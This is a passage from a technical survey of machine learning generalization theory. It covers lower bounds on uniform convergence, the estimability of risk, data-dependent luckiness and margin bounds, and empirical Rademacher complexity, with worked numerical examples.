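A test example has a 35% chance of matching one of the 693 inputs that appeared once in training. On those inputs the interpolant predicts the noisy training label, which adds σ² to its error on average. Its excess risk is therefore at least about 0.35σ², and any valid bound on that risk must be at least as large.

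The last step is to produce the same interpolants from a distribution on which they predict well. When an input appears twice with different labels, no function fits both, and the least-norm solution fits their average. Merging the repeats into one example with the averaged label therefore leaves the interpolant unchanged. Bartlett and Long take the Gaussian inputs of the harmless distribution and label each one with an average of several noisy labels, drawing the number of labels to match the merged examples. A sample of about 1,000 examples from this adjusted distribution has the same distribution as the merged sample, so the interpolants also have the same distribution. But under the adjusted distribution, new inputs never coincide with training inputs, and the excess risk is small.

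The proof needs the second condition because the two cases still differ, though only in sample size (1,386 against 1,000). If the bound is at least 0.35σ² for some hypothesis at n = 1,386, it is at least the constant 0.35σ²/c for the same hypothesis at n = 1,000.

The interpolants are indistinguishable, but one sample has about 307 repeated inputs and the other has none. Access to the sample can help here, though this is an inference from the proof, not a claim Bartlett and Long make. A bound that depends on S could be large when inputs repeat and small when they do not. The number of repeats also measures how much the test data will overlap with the training data. With 100,000 equally likely inputs, 1,000 draws would contain about five repeats, and the overlap would be 1%.

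Counting repeats deals with this one construction but is not a general method. Bartlett and Long point out that whether overfitting is benign depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction, and that when it is benign, the sample gives a very poor estimate of those variances. An assumption about the distribution would also avoid the theorem. For example, a bound stated only for inputs with a continuous density does not have to hold on a distribution with 2n possible inputs.

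### Bounds that use the whole sample

Gastpar and colleagues asked how good a bound can be if it may use both the learned hypothesis and every training example. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every algorithm and every distribution, and they study this through a property called estimability. A class H is (ε, δ, n)-estimable if there is a function E(h, S), the estimator, such that

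|E(h_S, S) − L_D(h_S)| < ε with probability at least 1 − δ,

for every algorithm that returns hypotheses in H and every distribution on which some hypothesis in H has zero risk. Adding ε to an accurate estimator gives an upper bound that exceeds the risk by less than 2ε, and a uniformly tight bound is itself an accurate estimator. Held-out test data does not count, because the estimator may use only the training sample.

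Gastpar and colleagues prove that if H has VC dimension V and n is at most V/2, every estimator has an error of at least 1/8, minus a term that vanishes as V grows. To see why, take V = 1,000 pictures that the class shatters, and let D choose uniformly among them. Choose the true labelling at random from all 2^1000 possibilities, train on 500 examples, and compare two situations:

- The algorithm has a favourite labelling, which it returns whenever it fits the sample, and this happens to be the true one. The risk is 0.
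- The algorithm picks at random among all the labellings that fit the sample. At least 500 pictures are missing from the sample and it gets about half of them wrong, so the risk is about 25% or more.

In both situations h_S is a random labelling that fits the sample, so the pair (h_S, S), and therefore the estimate, has the same distribution. An estimate of 12.5% is off by at least about 12.5 points in each situation, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. An estimator that is right at least half the time in the first situation must be wrong about half the time or more in the second. For general n the estimation error is about (V − n)/4V, which approaches 1/4 when the sample is much smaller than V.

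The second situation resembles the random-label experiment, in which networks memorized the training labels and did no better than chance on other data. For networks trained by SGD, a measurable quantity such as the size of the weights might well distinguish memorizers from networks trained on true labels. The theorem allows this, because it excludes only a measure that works for all algorithms, including one that happens to favour a complicated labelling that is correct.

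Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers many published bounds when they are applied to large networks, including those based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, several norms of the weights, and the flatness of the loss around the solution. They offer it as a partial explanation of why Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen bounds and found none that was uniformly tight. They acknowledge that theorists can disagree about which bounds the theorem covers.

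### Bounds that also use the algorithm

The argument with 1,000 pictures works because the estimator has no information about the algorithm. Such information can help a great deal. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same hypothesis, then by Hoeffding's inequality the training error is an excellent estimate of the risk. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also consider estimators E(A, S) that are given a complete description of the algorithm A.

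Parity functions illustrate the trade-off they find between learning well and being estimable. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Let the inputs be strings of 100 random bits, and consider an algorithm that returns a parity of some of the first 20 bits whenever one fits the sample. Suppose the true function is a random parity of this kind, with bit 21 also included with probability 1/2.

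With 20 training examples, there is a 29% chance that the inputs are linearly independent on the first 20 bits (in arithmetic modulo 2). Every labelling of the sample then matches exactly one parity of those bits, and the algorithm returns that parity. The risk is 0 if the true function ignores bit 21, because the algorithm has then found the true function, and 1/2 if it includes bit 21. The training labels are equally likely in both cases, so the sample and the algorithm give no information about which case holds. Any estimate is at least 1/4 away from one of the two risks, so the estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least half of 29%, or about 14%.

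This matches the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues, who prove an error of 1/4 with probability 0.14 for every algorithm with such a preference, including randomized ones. For deterministic algorithms and at least six examples, they raise the probability to 0.32. They also study the analogous functions with 11 possible labels, about as many as in MNIST or CIFAR-10. The risk is then either 0 or about 0.91, and the estimator is off by about 0.45 with probability above 0.4, which is little better than choosing between the two values at random.

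The general theorem applies to any class that we can divide into functions the algorithm learns and other functions that often produce similar-looking samples. Let α be a level of risk that no algorithm can reliably beat across the whole class, and let ε be the algorithm's risk on the functions it learns. The best estimate of the algorithm's risk is then off by at least (α − ε)/2, with a probability that depends on how similar the samples are. This minimum error grows as the algorithm does better on the functions it learns. For parities, α is 1/2 and ε is 0, so the error is at least 1/4.

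Parities are very different from the functions used to classify photographs. Gastpar and colleagues reply that even a simple fully connected network can represent parities, and that SGD provably learns suitable sets of them on some specially designed architectures. These facts make the result relevant to some neural networks, but they are not evidence about the functions that image classifiers learn in practice.

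### Whether a bound has to be tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues describe their results as more general and stronger than those of Nagarajan and Kolter and of Bartlett and Long, because they cover every kind of algorithm-dependent bound and many algorithms. But their estimability results are weaker in one respect, because they apply only when a single estimator must work for many distributions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that uniform convergence fails on a single fixed distribution, where estimating the risk is trivial because the constant 0 is almost exactly right.

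Gastpar and colleagues themselves list other objections. They call a setting overparameterized when no algorithm can reliably learn all the distributions under consideration. This definition may not describe the cases that interest practitioners. Published bounds may also rest on assumptions that the theorems don't cover. Finally, uniform tightness is arguably unimportant, because anyone can check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained model.

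The last objection is persuasive if the goal is explanation. A theory of why networks recognize photographs has to give good bounds for photographs, but it can give poor ones for random parities. Valle-Pérez and Louis derived a bound of this sort from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a function drawn from the prior fits the training labels. They tested it on 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound was non-vacuous and tracked changes in test error across datasets, architectures and training set sizes, but it could not capture differences between optimizers. It covers functions drawn from the Bayesian posterior, so applying it to networks trained by SGD requires assuming that SGD behaves similarly.

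Even so, the theorems imply that a bound of this kind works because the data suit it, and theorists usually don't specify which data those are. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that they state either the distributions for which a bound should be tight or assumptions about the algorithm that exclude the trade-off.

Standard capacity measures do not contain such a preference. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that flipping the output of every classifier in a class wherever some fixed function equals 1 does not change the VC dimension. Adding a fixed function to every member of a real-valued class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, and applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and posterior leaves the PAC-Bayes bound on the generalization gap unchanged. Bounds for linear predictors seem to favour small weights, but only because the usual proof centres the class at zero.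 A class of the same radius centred at any other fixed weight vector would have the same bound.

They give an example in arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose an unknown function takes the values 4, 8 and 11 at the inputs 4, 8 and 11. The function x, which has the form ax + b, fits the data and predicts 0 at the input 0. A function of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b also fits the data but predicts 9. Each form gives a family of 19² = 361 functions, so the finite-class bound is the same whichever family we choose in advance. The bound gives no reason to expect the chosen family to fit the next dataset.

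### Which algorithms have tight bounds

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues require less of the estimator, which only has to be accurate on average over a fixed family of distributions. They draw a distribution D uniformly from the family, draw a sample S from D, and require the estimate to be within ε of the risk with probability at least 1 − δ over both draws.

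Some algorithms fail even this test. For any class with a large enough VC dimension V, and any n up to √V/10, there is a set F of hypotheses and a matching family of distributions such that, if an algorithm returns a member of F whenever one fits the sample, every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. With a VC dimension of 100 million, this covers only samples of up to 1,000 examples, whereas the 2023 theorem for unknown algorithms allows n up to V/2. Gastpar and colleagues leave open what happens between √V and V. A second theorem gives nearly the same numbers for algorithms that favour a suitably sized set of functions in which any two disagree on about half of the inputs, as parities do.

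A tight bound does exist for an algorithm and family if the risk of the learned hypothesis changes little when several training examples are removed. Gastpar and colleagues also show that a tight bound exists exactly when the conditional variance of the risk given S is small. The risk can vary because several distributions in the family may still be possible after we have seen S, and the risk of h_S may differ between them. In the parity example with independent inputs, the risk is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the variance is 1/16.

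This characterization nearly restates the problem, since the average squared error of the best estimator is the conditional variance. But it makes clear that the sample has to determine only the risk of h_S, and need not identify which of the distributions considered possible generated the data. Computing the variance still requires a list of possible distributions with weights, which nobody has for photographs.

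Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$*, look instead at how much the output of a randomized algorithm varies between samples. Let p(w|S) be the probability density with which the algorithm returns weights w after training on S. One of their bounds limits the average generalization gap, for losses between 0 and 1, to

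(1/(2√n)) ∫ √Var_S[p(w|S)] dw.

The integral is small if the algorithm behaves similarly on most samples from D, but it can be very large otherwise. For a deterministic algorithm that returns each of K hypotheses equally often, the integral is about √K, so the bound is below 1 only when K is less than about 4n. The finite-class bound is far better for such an algorithm because it grows with the logarithm of K. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues acknowledge that the integral can be very large and hard to estimate for overparameterized models, and they derive versions based on the model's outputs or losses.

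The integral depends on D through the variation between samples, so this bound belongs in the last row of the table. *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (2023) gives a distribution-dependent bound for finite classes that is "perfectly tight" for interpolating models, even when the class is overparameterized. Tightness alone is easy to achieve with enough information about D, since anyone who knew D completely could calculate the risk of h_S directly. A distribution-dependent bound is useful as an explanation if it identifies the property of D that makes the risk small. Certifying a particular trained network also requires establishing that property from data or justifying it as an assumption.

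## Structural risk minimization with a hierarchy chosen by the data

A bound can hold for every distribution but be small only for favourable ones, provided we can tell from the training sample whether the distribution is favourable. *Structural Risk Minimization Over Data-Dependent Hierarchies* (Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues, 1998) gave a general method for building such bounds, two decades before Nagarajan and Kolter's result. It extended Vapnik's technique for choosing between classes of different capacity by using the sample to decide how to sort the hypotheses into classes.

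### Classes fixed in advance

Vapnik's structural risk minimization starts with nested classes H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ H₃ ⊂ …, fixed before anyone sees the data. The learner finds the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk in each class, adds to that risk a penalty that grows with the capacity of the class, and keeps the hypothesis with the lowest total. If the penalty is an upper bound on the generalization gap, the total is an upper bound on the risk.

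For this to work, the bounds for all the classes must hold at once. We can ensure this by giving each class H_k a share p_k of the failure probability δ, where the shares add up to at most 1, and replacing δ with p_kδ in the bound for H_k. By the union bound, the probability that any of the bounds fails is then at most δ. Herbrich, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor call this stratification in *Sparsity vs. Large Margins for Linear Classifiers* (2000), and note that the shares can express a prior belief about which class we will choose after seeing the data.

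Suppose H_k contains 10^k hypotheses, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and p_k = 2^(−k). With made-up training errors, the finite-class formula gives:

| Class | Number of hypotheses | Lowest training error | Penalty | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 10 | 20% | 5.8% | 25.8% |
| H₃ | 1,000 | 8% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| H₆ | 1,000,000 | 5% | 10.4% | 15.4% |
| H₁₂ | 10¹² | 4% | 14.1% | 18.1% |

The learner picks the hypothesis from H₆. If we had committed to H₆ in advance, the penalty would have been 9.4%, so keeping the choice open adds only about one percentage point to it.

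*Model Selection and Error Estimation* (2000) points out that penalties based on the VC dimension hold for every distribution, so they can be too large for the actual distribution. In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii proposed computing the penalty from the sample instead. His method keeps the classes fixed, whereas Shawe-Taylor and colleagues let the classes depend on the sample as well.

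### Why the sample cannot simply choose

The support vector machine, a linear classifier developed by Vapnik and co-workers, was the main reason for wanting a hierarchy chosen by the data. It picks the hyperplane that separates the two labels with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training point. It often predicted well even when the data had so many coordinates that the VC bound was vacuous. A natural explanation is that large-margin hyperplanes form a small class, but nobody can define that class before seeing the data, because the margin depends on the sample as well as the hyperplane. A hyperplane far from every point in one sample may run through the middle of another.

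The usual formula can give a false guarantee if we choose the class after seeing the data. Among the million hypotheses that guess labels at random, the lowest training error on 10,000 examples is about 47.6%. If we then declare that H₁ contains only the hypothesis with that error, with p₁ = 1/2, the formula gives a penalty of 1.5% and a bound of 49.1%, but the true risk is 50%. The proof fails because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a hypothesis fixed in advance, and here we used the sample to choose the hypothesis in H₁.

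### The ghost sample

Shawe-Taylor and colleagues repaired the proof by looking more closely at the step that replaces the risk with errors on a second sample. Suppose a hypothesis h makes no errors on S but has risk above ε. Let T be a second sample of n examples, called the ghost sample because it exists only in the proof. Unless εn is very small, h gets at least εn/2 of the ghost examples wrong with probability at least 1/2. The probability that such an h exists is therefore at most twice the probability that some hypothesis makes no errors on S and at least εn/2 errors on T.

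The second probability is easier to bound because it involves only 2n examples. We pair each example in S with one in T and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. All 2n examples are independent draws from D, so swapping does not change the probabilities. If one particular labelling of the 2n inputs is wrong in r places, the chance that all r errors end up in T is at most 2^(−r), which is less than one in a million for 20 errors.

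Finally, we multiply this chance by the number of labellings that the hypotheses can produce on the 2n inputs. The classical proof counts every labelling that the class can produce, which is why the VC dimension enters the bound. The bound would be smaller if we could restrict the count to hypotheses that share some favourable property with the learned one, such as a large margin. But swapping examples between S and T changes the margin on S. The proof therefore needs a ranking based on all 2n inputs, and the learner sees only half of them.

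### Luckiness and probable smoothness

A luckiness function Λ(S, h) assigns a number to each hypothesis h on a sample S, with higher numbers for hypotheses better suited to the sample. For any set of inputs Z, let N(Z, h) be the number of labellings of Z produced by hypotheses at least as lucky as h on Z. If h is near the top of the ranking, N(Z, h) is small, even if the whole class is very large.

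The key requirement is that luckiness on S predicts this count on S and T together. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues call it probable smoothness. In its simplest form, it requires a function φ such that, for every distribution and with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h with no errors on S satisfies

N(S ∪ T, h) ≤ φ(Λ(S, h), δ).

The definition also lets us delete a small fraction of the 2n points before counting, but this adds a term to the bound.

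The count can change, for example, when random guessers are ranked by training accuracy. Out of a million guessers, the luckiest ranks first on S, but it is right only about half the time on the ghost sample, so a few hundred others typically rank above it on the combined sample. A valid φ has to allow for this drop in rank.

When probable smoothness holds, the trading argument goes through with N in place of the full number of labellings. If no points need deleting, the main theorem takes the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ, any h with no training errors and φ(Λ(S, h), p_kδ/4) ≤ 2^k has

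L_D(h) ≤ (2/n) (k + log₂(4/(p_kδ))).

The formula does not include the VC dimension, so with n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, k = 100 and equal shares p_k = 1/20,000, the bound is 2.4% even for a class of infinite VC dimension. As in structural risk minimization, the shares account for not knowing k in advance.

Shawe-Taylor and colleagues gave four examples of luckiness functions. One is based on the VC dimension measured on the sample, which is the size of the largest subset of training inputs that the class shatters. If 5,000 training inputs have 1,000 coordinates each but all lie in the same 10-dimensional subspace, hyperplanes through the origin can shatter at most 10 of them.

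We still need to show that the ghost inputs lie in the subspace. If 120 points lay outside a fixed subspace, the chance that all of them landed in T would be at most 2^(−120). But the subspace depends on the training data, so we have to sum this bound over every set of 10 points among the 10,000 that could span it, about 2^111 sets in all. The probability that 120 or more ghost inputs lie outside the subspace is therefore at most 2^(−9), or about 0.2%. Otherwise, deleting at most 119 points is enough to keep the dimension low on the rest.

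### Margins and the fat-shattering dimension

Counting large-margin classifiers requires a version of the VC dimension that ignores small differences in a function's output. A class F of real-valued functions γ-shatters m inputs x₁, …, x_m if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_m such that, for each of the 2^m ways to label the inputs "up" or "down", some f in F has f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ at every "up" input and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ at every "down" input. The fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) is the size of the largest set that F γ-shatters.

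Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, proved that for any bounded class of real-valued functions and any scale γ, uniform convergence at scale γ is possible exactly when the fat-shattering dimension fat(γ′) is finite for every γ′ above γ. Both conditions are equivalent to being able to learn nearly as well as the best function in the class, at scale γ/2, without assuming that any function in the class fits the data. Whether a bound is useful for a given sample size n also depends on how large the dimension is.

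For linear functions, the dimension can be small however many coordinates there are. A weight vector that gives outputs of ±γ on m perpendicular inputs of length R must have a squared length of at least mγ²/R². If its length is 1, then m can be at most R²/γ². Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998), in *Data-Dependent Structural Risk Minimisation for Perceptron Decision Trees*, quote the general result from the work on data-dependent hierarchies. For unit weight vectors, thresholds of size at most R, and inputs with N coordinates in a ball of radius R,

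fat(γ) ≤ min(9R²/γ², N + 1) + 1.

They also quote the margin bound. If a classifier makes no training errors and its smallest margin is γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ its risk is at most

(2/n) (k log₂(8en/k) log₂(32n) + log₂(8n/δ)), where k is the upper bound on fat(γ/8).

The factor of 8 and the product of two logarithms arise because the proof uses a cover instead of counting labellings. A cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within γ/2 of one on the list at all 2n inputs. A classifier with margin γ on S then has a stand-in on the list with a margin above γ/2 on S. If the classifier gets a ghost example wrong, its stand-in either gets it wrong too or has a margin below γ/2 there. The stand-in's margin therefore separates the ghost examples that the classifier gets wrong from every example in S, and the trading argument works as before. A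 lemma by Noga Alon and colleagues bounds the length of the list using the fat-shattering dimension at a quarter of the cover's scale, or γ/8. The logarithm of this bound includes the product of the two logarithms.

The bound is smallest when the margin γ equals the radius R, the largest value the ball allows. For inputs with many coordinates, k is then 9 × 64 + 1 = 577. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 7.8 at n = 30,000 and 1.2 at n = 300,000, and it drops below 1 at about n = 374,000. Reaching 5% takes more than 12 million examples. If the radius is ten times the margin, the bound stays above 1 until n is about 50 million.

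These numbers are worse than they look, because when both labels occur and R = γ, all the training inputs with one label must be at a single point on the edge of the ball, and all those with the other must be at the opposite point. If we had known beforehand that there were only two possible inputs, there would be four possible classifiers, and the finite-class bound for zero training error would drop below 1 with five examples. The margin bound is valuable because it needs no such knowledge, but its constants make it a poor numerical guarantee. Herbrich and colleagues say that even improved versions would be trivial in most practical applications.

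Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini point out that nobody can promise a large margin before seeing the data, so only the VC bound is available at that stage. Lower bounds show that some distributions are as hard as the VC bound suggests, so a better bound is possible after seeing the data only because the distribution turned out to be favourable. The learner finds this out from the margin, without assuming anything about the distribution.

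They also tested whether larger margins help in practice. They trained decision trees that split the data with a hyperplane at each node, then replaced each hyperplane with the largest-margin one that made the same split of the training data. Test accuracy rose on all four datasets, for example from 93.52% to 95.37% on breast cancer data and from 81.43% to 84.29% on Boston house prices. The test sets were small, and the gain on the cancer data is two more correct cases out of 108. The experiment gives some support to preferring large margins, but they did not use the bound to predict the accuracy. For the cancer tree, which has one node, nine attributes and 249 training examples, the bound on the error rate is above 1.

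### Measuring more than the margin

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson extended the approach in two papers. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997) measured luckiness by the size of a ball that fits inside the region of parameter space where hypotheses agree with all the training labels. A Bayesian would treat a large region as strong evidence for the model, and the paper turned this into a guarantee that holds even if the prior is wrong. This analysis was an early step towards PAC-Bayes bounds. *Generalization Performance of Classifiers in Terms of Observed Covering Numbers* (1999) measured the size of the cover on the training inputs instead of the worst case over all possible inputs.

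The 1999 result applies to classifiers that fit the whole sample with margin γ. Antos, Kégl and colleagues (2002), in *Data-dependent margin-based generalization bounds for classification*, allowed exceptions. Let L_S^γ(f) be the fraction of training examples on which f has a margin below γ, and let d_S be the size of the largest subset of the training inputs that the class shatters at scale γ/8. With probability above 1 − δ, every f in the class has risk at most

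L_S^γ(f) + √( (1/n) (9d_S + 12.5 ln(8/δ)) ln(32en/d_S) ln(128n) ).

They also proved a version that is tighter when few training examples have small margins. If there are none, it becomes

(1/n) (18d_S + 25 ln(8/δ)) ln(32en/d_S) ln(128n).

The improvement comes from d_S, which can be far smaller than the worst-case dimension. Antos and colleagues give an example with functions on a line, each a weighted average of ramps with slope at most 2α. For the output to change by 2γ across a gap of width g, the ramps crossing the gap need a total weight of at least γ/(αg). Since the weights add up to 1, the class can γ-shatter a set of points only if the sum of 1/g over the gaps is at most α/γ. They show that this condition is also sufficient.

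Suppose α/γ = 100 and the inputs lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the data include eleven evenly spaced points. These have ten gaps of 0.1, so the sum is exactly 100 and the class shatters all eleven. If the data instead form two clusters around 1/4 and 3/4, each 0.01 wide, any three points include two that are at most 0.01 apart. That gap alone contributes at least 100 to the sum, and the other gap takes it over the limit, so the class can't shatter three points. The dimension measured on this sample is 2, however many points it contains.

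The gain is not always this large. For 1,000 points spread uniformly between 0 and 1, Antos and colleagues found that the measured dimension was only about 20% below the worst case when α/γ was high. Measuring the dimension can also be hard. Their algorithm for the ramp functions takes a number of steps proportional to n² times the dimension. For functions of several variables with bounded slope, they proved that exact measurement is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method, so they used a greedy approximation.

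Herbrich and colleagues made a much larger improvement by combining the margin with sparsity, the property that only a few training examples determine the classifier. If s examples determine it, the other n − s can serve as test data. This idea comes from compression schemes, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proposed in 1986. With κ equal to R²/γ² + 1, rounded up, their bound is

(κ ln(en/κ) + 2 ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − s).

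This bound applies only to new examples that fall outside the margin. Herbrich and colleagues left open whether the same could be proved for all new examples. This bound was 0.29 on artificial data with 50 coordinates and 100 training examples, of which the classifier used 25. The margin bound would need 153,892 examples to reach the same value, even in the most favourable case and with a tighter estimate of the fat-shattering dimension than the one above.

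For two opposite points, with R = γ and δ = 0.05, the bounds drop below 1 at very different sample sizes:

| Bound | Capacity | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, margin | 577 | 374,000 |
| The same with the tighter estimate of dimension | 64 | 35,000 |
| Antos and colleagues, dimension measured on the sample | 2 | 36,000 |
| Herbrich and colleagues, margin and sparsity (two examples determine the classifier) | 2 | 17 |

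Measuring the dimension reduces the capacity from 577 to 2, but the term 25 ln(8/δ) and the two logarithms still keep the bound above 1 until the sample reaches tens of thousands of examples. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) later tightened the 1998 margin bound by a factor of log² n and gave much smaller constants.

### Ranking the algorithm and sample together

The luckiness functions of 1998 all rank hypotheses regardless of which algorithm produced them. Herbrich and Williamson (2002), in *Algorithmic Luckiness*, instead defined luckiness for the algorithm and the sample together. The proof then has to cover only the hypotheses the algorithm would return when trained on any n of the 2n examples in the combined sample. It can ignore every other hypothesis in the class, even one with a large margin.

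Sparsity shows how much this can lower the bound. Suppose that 10 of the n = 10,000 training examples always determine the hypothesis an algorithm returns. There are about 2^121 ways to choose 10 examples from 20,000, so the algorithm can return at most that many hypotheses. If the returned hypothesis has no training errors, the trading argument bounds its risk by (2/10,000)(121 + log₂(2/δ)), or 2.5% with δ = 0.05. This bound does not depend on the number of coordinates. For the maximum-margin classifier, Herbrich and Williamson derived a bound that uses the margin, the sparsity and how tightly the training inputs cluster.

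Herbrich and Williamson stress that earlier frameworks, apart from compression, relied on uniform convergence even though the goal was to bound the risk of a single learned hypothesis. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (2002) takes a related approach in which the sample determines the hypothesis class itself and the learner then minimizes empirical risk within that class.

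### Margin luckiness on a classifier that fits noise

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier is a good test of these ideas. Its weights combine a useful signal with noise from the training inputs. Their mirrored sample does not rule out the margin bound, because that bound covers only classifiers with no training errors.

The bound is vacuous anyway. The score on a training example is about 36 and the weight vector has length 6√n, so the distance from a training point to the boundary is about 36/(6√n) = 6/√n. The inputs have length R ≈ √32. The squared ratio of radius to margin is therefore

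R²/γ² ≈ 32 / (36/n) ≈ 0.9n.

As with the standard Rademacher bound, more data does not help. At scale γ/8, the estimate of the fat-shattering dimension is about 512n, or 512,000 for a sample of 1,000 points. Even if we dropped every logarithm and constant, leaving R²/γ² divided by n, the result would be 0.9, while the true risk is about 0.00004.

No other algorithm could find a hyperplane through the origin with a much larger margin on the sample. For any unit weight vector w, the smallest margin is at most the average margin, w·(Σ yᵢxᵢ)/n. This average is at most the length of Σ yᵢxᵢ divided by n, or 6√n/n = 6/√n. The learned classifier's margin is already close to this limit.

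Measuring the dimension on the sample does not help either. With a million noise coordinates, the 1,000 training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, so unit weight vectors can shatter all of them at scale γ/8. d_S therefore equals n, and the bound of Antos and colleagues for classifiers with no small margins is about 950.

Training the same classifier on coin-flip labels shows why the margin is uninformative here. Each training score would be about 32, all of it from the example's own noise, and the weight vector would have length √(32n). The distance to the boundary would be 5.7/√n instead of 6/√n, and R²/γ² would be n instead of 0.9n. The margin is only about 6% smaller than with true labels, yet the risk is 50%. A bound that depends only on R²/γ² and n has to be at least about 0.5 for coin-flip labels, so it could be close to zero for true labels only if it changed abruptly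 as R²/γ² went from 0.9n to n.

Ranking the algorithm together with the sample allows more options, but sparsity doesn't help because every training example adds a term to the weights. The n coin tosses can produce 2^n training sets, and counting a separate hypothesis for each gives a bound above 2. But almost all of these hypotheses label all 2n examples correctly, so they nearly always agree. A luckiness function would have to measure this agreement from S alone.

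The sample does contain the necessary information. Removing an example from training would lower its score from about 36 to about 4, the same as a new example's. With random labels, removing it would lower the score to about 0. The margin does not reflect this difference because it includes the example's own noise. Letting the data choose the class therefore does not by itself explain why this classifier generalizes.

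## Capacity measured on the training sample and the training trajectory

Theorists call a bound data-dependent for two reasons. Some bounds fix the class of hypotheses in advance and use the sample only to estimate its capacity. Others let the set of hypotheses change with the sample, for example by including only the weights that one training run passes through. Nagarajan and Kolter's result applies to a fixed class, however well we estimate its capacity, but not to a set that changes with the sample.

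### Estimating the capacity of a fixed class

The Rademacher complexity R_n(H) averages over samples as well as coin tosses. The empirical Rademacher complexity keeps the observed sample and averages only over the tosses:

R̂_S(H) = E_σ[ sup over h in H of | (1/n) Σ σᵢ · loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) | ].

Koltchinskii used the value from a single round of tosses as his penalty. He showed that computing it for classification amounts to minimizing the training error on randomly relabelled examples. For losses between 0 and 1, the probability that R_n(H) exceeds the penalty by more than ε is at most exp(−nε²/2), which is about 5% for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.024. If the search misses the best-fitting hypothesis, the penalty is too small and the guarantee no longer holds.

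Linear functions w·x with weights of length at most B need no search. For given tosses, Σ σᵢ(w·xᵢ) equals w·v, where v = Σ σᵢxᵢ. This is largest when w points along v, which gives B‖v‖. The squared length of v is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs plus cross terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), which average to zero over the tosses. The average length of v is therefore at most the square root of Σ‖xᵢ‖², and the complexity of the outputs is at most

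(B/n) √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²).

Bartlett and Mendelson prove this for linear functions and for kernel methods. The formula uses the lengths of the actual inputs and does not depend on the number of coordinates. If inputs can be as long as 10 but their average squared length in the sample is 1, the measured value is a tenth of the worst case.

For a classifier whose training margins are all at least γ, their theorem bounds the risk by 4/γ times this quantity, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. With the weights, inputs and margins of Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the main term is 4 × 6√n × √(32n) / (36n), or about 3.8 for any n.

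### Why a better measurement does not help

Smaller constants would not make the bound useful. By an inequality in Koltchinskii's proof, 2R_n(H) is at least the average over samples of the largest absolute gap in the class, which Nagarajan and Kolter showed to be almost 1. We can also calculate R_n(H) directly for the class of all classifiers that their algorithm might return. We take a sample of 1,000 examples, toss a coin for each σᵢ, reverse the noise in every example with σᵢ = +1, and train on the result. The new classifier scores about −28 on the original versions of the reversed examples and about 36 on the rest, so it misclassifies exactly the original examples with σᵢ = +1. The average of σᵢ times the loss is then about 1/2, which makes 2R_n(H) about 1. Even the exact value of R_n(H) therefore gives a vacuous bound, although nearly every classifier in the class has a tiny risk.

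Measuring quantities on the training sample can still improve bounds for deep networks. The product of the layers' spectral norms bounds how much a network can stretch any input. If each of five layers can triple some vector's length, the product is 243, but the layers may stretch small changes around real inputs by a factor of only 1.2 each, or about 2.5 in total. In 2019 Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma replaced the product with quantities measured on the training examples: the size of each hidden layer's output, and the layer Jacobians, which give the change in one layer's output when an earlier layer's output changes slightly. When these quantities are small, the bound grows polynomially with depth instead of exponentially. But a linear classifier's Jacobian is its weight vector at every input, so the method doesn't improve the bound in the linear example.

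### A different set for each sample

*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) describes learning in two stages. The sample S determines a set of hypotheses H_S, and the algorithm then picks h_S from that set. The analysis reduces to ordinary uniform convergence if H_S is the same for every sample, and to studying a single algorithm's output if H_S contains only h_S. Between these extremes, H_S might contain all linear classifiers built on features learned from S, or all the networks in one training run.

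The quantity to bound is now the largest value of L_D(h) − L_S(h) for h in H_S, so each set is used only with the sample that produced it. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument evaluates h_S on the reversed sample S′, but h_S need not belong to the set for S′, so that evaluation no longer matters.

In the linear example with n = 1,000 and a million noise coordinates, suppose training has used 90 of the examples. The score on a new example has mean 0.36 and standard deviation 0.30, so the risk is about 12%. The classifier gets all 90 used examples right and errs on the other 910 at about the same rate as on new ones, so the training error is about 11%. This gap of one percentage point is the largest in the run, apart from chance fluctuations of a few points, whereas the largest gap over all the classifiers the algorithm might return on different samples is almost 100 points.

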